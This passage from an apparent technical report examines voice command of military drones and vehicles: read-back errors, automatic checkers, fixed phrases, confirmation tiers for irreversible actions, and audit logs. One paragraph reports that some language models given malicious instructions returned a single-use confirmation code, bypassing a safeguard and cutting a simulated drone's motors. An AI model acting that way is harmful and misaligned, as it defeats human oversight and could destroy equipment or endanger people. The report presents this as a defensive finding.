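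Partial deletions are harder to notice. If an operator orders Bravo two to hold at Line Amber and then return to base, the operator may hear the first half read back correctly and miss that the second half is gone. Short orders help. Prinzo and colleagues found that pilots left out more as messages covered more topics, and that wrong values also became more common once a message covered two or more topics. They recommend no more than three topics per transmission. SOCOM's request for several commands at once conflicts with this advice, unless the system numbers each command and reads it back.

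### Questions and automatic checks

When the system can identify the doubtful value, asking about that value takes less time than repeating the whole order. "Until one four one five, or one four five zero?" takes a few seconds and gives the operator a clear choice. "Until one four one five, correct?" is worse because the operator may say "yes" by reflex, and recognisers sometimes transcribe a "yes" that nobody said.

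People, too, mostly ask about the words that recognisers find hard. In the 2006 recordings, pilots asked controllers to repeat or confirm something 112 times, and 67.5 per cent of these requests involved the name of a place or control facility. Prinzo and colleagues suggest that controllers should repeat such names and spell them if necessary. Operators could do the same with village names, provided the software recognises spelling as part of the order.

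Software can also check read-backs, although the published systems have mainly checked those made by pilots. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) describes methods that together detected 81 per cent of read-back errors in recordings from Icelandic airspace. Deng and colleagues report that a language model reached 91 per cent accuracy on partly synthetic conversations.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,000 written read-backs, 700 of which contained a deliberate error. Without extra training or detailed instructions, the models judged 71 to 79 per cent correctly, while calling every read-back wrong would have scored 70 per cent. Three small models reached 93 to 95 per cent after training. Dropped conditions remained difficult to catch, such as when "climb after passing RIVER" was read back as "climb". An order to hold position "unless a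 threat crosses Line Bravo" contains a similar condition that a read-back could drop. Most checks also took between 1 and 3 seconds, which could use up all of SOCOM's limit.

False alarms are a bigger problem in ordinary use, because most read-backs are correct. In a test on one type of runway instruction, Chen and colleagues' software would have raised an alarm for 18 of 199 complete read-backs, or 9 per cent. If 10 of 1,000 read-backs were wrong, a checker with that false alarm rate and the Icelandic detection rate would raise about 90 false alarms and 8 real ones. Operators would soon learn to ignore them.

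A checker for vehicle orders also needs to compare each command with a source other than the transcript, since a command made from a wrong transcript will still match that transcript.

### Smaller vocabularies

Restricting what an operator can say reduces the number of errors that need checking. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* describes a system whose recogniser has a list of permitted phrases and labels everything else as unknown. The software looks for a phrase that activates or disconnects a drone, then for "stop" or "continue", then for a direction. It discards speech that matches none of these.

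The same system limits each order to moving the drone at most 1 metre sideways or half a metre up or down, and keeps the drone within 5 metres of an anchor point. But the anchor moves after each order, so a loop of twenty invented "go left" orders could take the drone 20 metres if nothing was in the way. The researchers tried the prototype only in a laboratory with a simulated drone and published no recognition error rate.

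SOCOM ruled out scripted commands, and soldiers would probably dislike a system that recognized only a few phrases. A compromise would let soldiers use their own words for routine tasks but require fixed, distinctive phrases for the few orders that could do the most harm.

US Navy training provides evidence that fixed phrases can work well. The Navy needed software to judge the spoken responses of trainee shipboard radio operators, and required 97 per cent of its judgements to be correct. *Automated Radio Operator Utterance Recognition for US Navy Training* (Ulinski, Medjuck and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that met this target by adding a great deal of support to a fairly ordinary recogniser.

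The researchers built a list of 1,650 responses that trainees had to repeat word for word, and made the recogniser favour the words in it. The software also had the expected response for each recording, so it only had to check whether the two matched. The researchers then listed common recognition errors as acceptable spellings, so "I" counted as "aye", "turban" as "turbine" and "loo boil" as "lube oil".

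| Version | Correct responses accepted | Incorrect responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative spellings | 1,702 of 3,310 (51.4%) | 9 of 1,646 (0.5%) |
| "I" accepted for "aye" | 2,979 of 3,310 (90.0%) | 28 of 1,646 (1.7%) |
| All alternative spellings | 3,227 of 3,310 (97.5%) | 41 of 1,646 (2.5%) |

One spelling rule produced most of the improvement. The added spellings also more than quadrupled the number of wrong responses that the software accepted. That trade-off is reasonable in a classroom, but it might be better for a military system to reject more correct orders and ask again.

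The 97.5 per cent figure would probably be lower in the field. Only 13 people made the recordings, in fairly quiet rooms, and the researchers removed speech that was unclear, slurred or too fast. They also refined the spellings using the same recordings that produced the reported result. Most of the incorrect responses came from deleting, adding or replacing words at random, which makes them easier to detect than "fifteen" for "fifty".

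A vehicle usually has no expected order to compare with the operator's speech, except when it asks for confirmation. If the operator must say "confirm cross Line Amber", the software can check the speech against a known phrase, as the Navy's grader does, and the speech recognizer is much less likely to invent that phrase than "yes".

### Stricter confirmation for irreversible actions

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, built a server that checks each command from a language model before it reaches a drone. If a command could destroy the drone, such as cutting its motors in flight, the server returns a plain-language statement of the consequence and a single-use code. It acts only if it receives the command again with the code before a time limit. The same action can be classed differently depending on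 the situation, so switching off the motors is routine on the ground but critical in the air.

In an emergency, landing and returning to the launch point need no code, so confirmation cannot delay a recovery. If data from the drone is missing or out of date, the server refuses take-offs and new movements but still lets the drone hold, land or return.

The tests revealed a serious weakness in the second step. The server sends the code to the language model, and some models that had received malicious instructions sent it back, which let them cut the motors of a simulated drone. Fixed limits on height, speed and area held in every case. For voice control, the request for approval therefore has to reach a person, through a channel on which the language model cannot reply.

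The person confirming an order also needs to be shown it in a form they can check. In *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026), a model turns an order into code, which goes to the simulated drone once the user confirms, but few soldiers could spot a wrong coordinate in code during a fight.

A workable scheme might look like this:

| Order | Before acting | Reason |
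|---|---|---|
| Abort, cease fire, hold | Nothing; report afterwards | Delay is usually worse than a false stop |
| Switch camera | Nothing; show the change | The operator can reverse it |
| Move within a safe area | Read back and allow a few seconds to cancel | A mistake wastes time |
| Cross Line Amber | Wait for a fixed phrase that names the line | The vehicle may not be able to return |
| Cut motors in flight | Wait for a fixed phrase and a separate button | The drone will crash |

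The categories depend on the situation. Holding still is safe for a drone over a training ground but may be fatal for a vehicle under fire.

### Habitual approval

An operator who approves hundreds of correct read-backs will tend to approve the next one without checking it. Wings magazine describes this problem in pilots who fly the same arrival several times a day. They come to expect the usual altitude and often hear it even when the controller gives a different one. Some find this hard to believe until they hear the recording. Controllers are prone to the same complacency. Pilots' expectations were among the most common causes of error in the incident reports that Cardosi and colleagues studied.

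Better speech recognition could make operators even less attentive to read-backs. They have much less reason to listen if one read-back in a thousand is wrong than if one in ten is, so the rare error is more likely to get through. This is an argument for asking for approval only when an order is risky or the system is unsure.

No one appears to have published the rate at which operators of voice-controlled vehicles approve wrong commands. Trainers could measure it by planting wrong read-backs in exercises and counting how many the operators accept.

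### Many vehicles on one channel

Confirmation also takes up radio time. A nine-word order, a full read-back and a one-word approval take about 8 seconds, so a shared voice channel can carry at most seven confirmed orders a minute. Twenty vehicles that each need an order every two minutes would require ten orders a minute.

Air traffic channels are less busy than this. Lennertz and colleagues found that speech occupied them 35 per cent of the time on average and 64 per cent in the busiest hour. They were busy during bad weather and heavy traffic, when pilots most needed to talk. Cardosi and colleagues list high controller workload as another common cause of errors, and warn against giving a string of instructions to different aircraft without pausing for replies.

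An advantage of software that coordinates a group is that one order to a whole formation needs only one read-back. The read-back should name the vehicles, since orders to "boats one to five" and "boats one to nine" would otherwise produce the same reply.

### When the reply cannot get through

In the Kansas City recordings, other transmissions wholly or partly blocked almost 2 per cent of the messages, even without an enemy. Jamming could block most messages. Breaking Defense reports that the guidance for the Orchestrator challenge requires software to show operators realistically whether they can communicate with the vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control".

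If no read-back arrives, the operator cannot tell whether the drone missed the order or received it and could not reply. The operator would naturally repeat the order, but a drone that received "climb ten metres" both times would climb twenty. Numbering each order would let the drone recognise the repeat. Absolute values such as "climb to one five zero metres" avoid the problem.

Suppose a vehicle, Bravo two, reads back an order to cross Line Amber and hears nothing. The operator may never have received the read-back, or may have approved or rejected it in a reply that was lost. Another round of confirmation doesn't remove the uncertainty, because whoever sends the last message can't tell whether it arrived. Commanders therefore have to decide beforehand what silence means, and for a risky action it should mean no. A short digital read-back may get through where speech does not, because it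 needs far less data and the equipment can send it repeatedly.

### Records that locate an error

Cardosi and colleagues describe the controllers' tapes as the only way to establish objectively what happened, because the people involved misremember as well as mishear. For a voice-controlled vehicle, investigators need more than the audio, because they have to compare the order at each stage.

| What the records show | Where the error arose |
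|---|---|
| The microphone recording contains "not", but the received audio does not | The radio link |
| The received audio contains "fifty", but the transcript reads "fifteen" | The recogniser |
| The received audio contains only noise, but the transcript contains an order | The recogniser invented it |
| The transcript is right, but the command is wrong | The language model |
| The command is right, but the vehicle did something else | The vehicle software |
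| The read-back showed the wrong value, and the operator approved it | An earlier stage made the error, and the operator missed it |

The comparison in the first row requires recordings at both ends of the radio link. The last row requires a record of exactly what the system displayed or played aloud, and of the operator's answer. Without that record, a log entry of "operator confirmed" could make the operator look responsible for a value that never appeared on the screen. A direct-audio model may not produce a transcript to compare.

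Ramos Silva and Burke's server records every decision, including refusals, in a log that the software can add to but not rewrite. The log has no digital signature, so someone with access to the computer could alter it without leaving proof. A military version would need signatures, synchronised clocks and a record of the software version used for each command.

The system should save the audio before any filter removes parts of it. If it stores only the recordings that produced a transcript, an "abort" that the filter removed will be missing from the log, and it will look as if the operator never gave the order.
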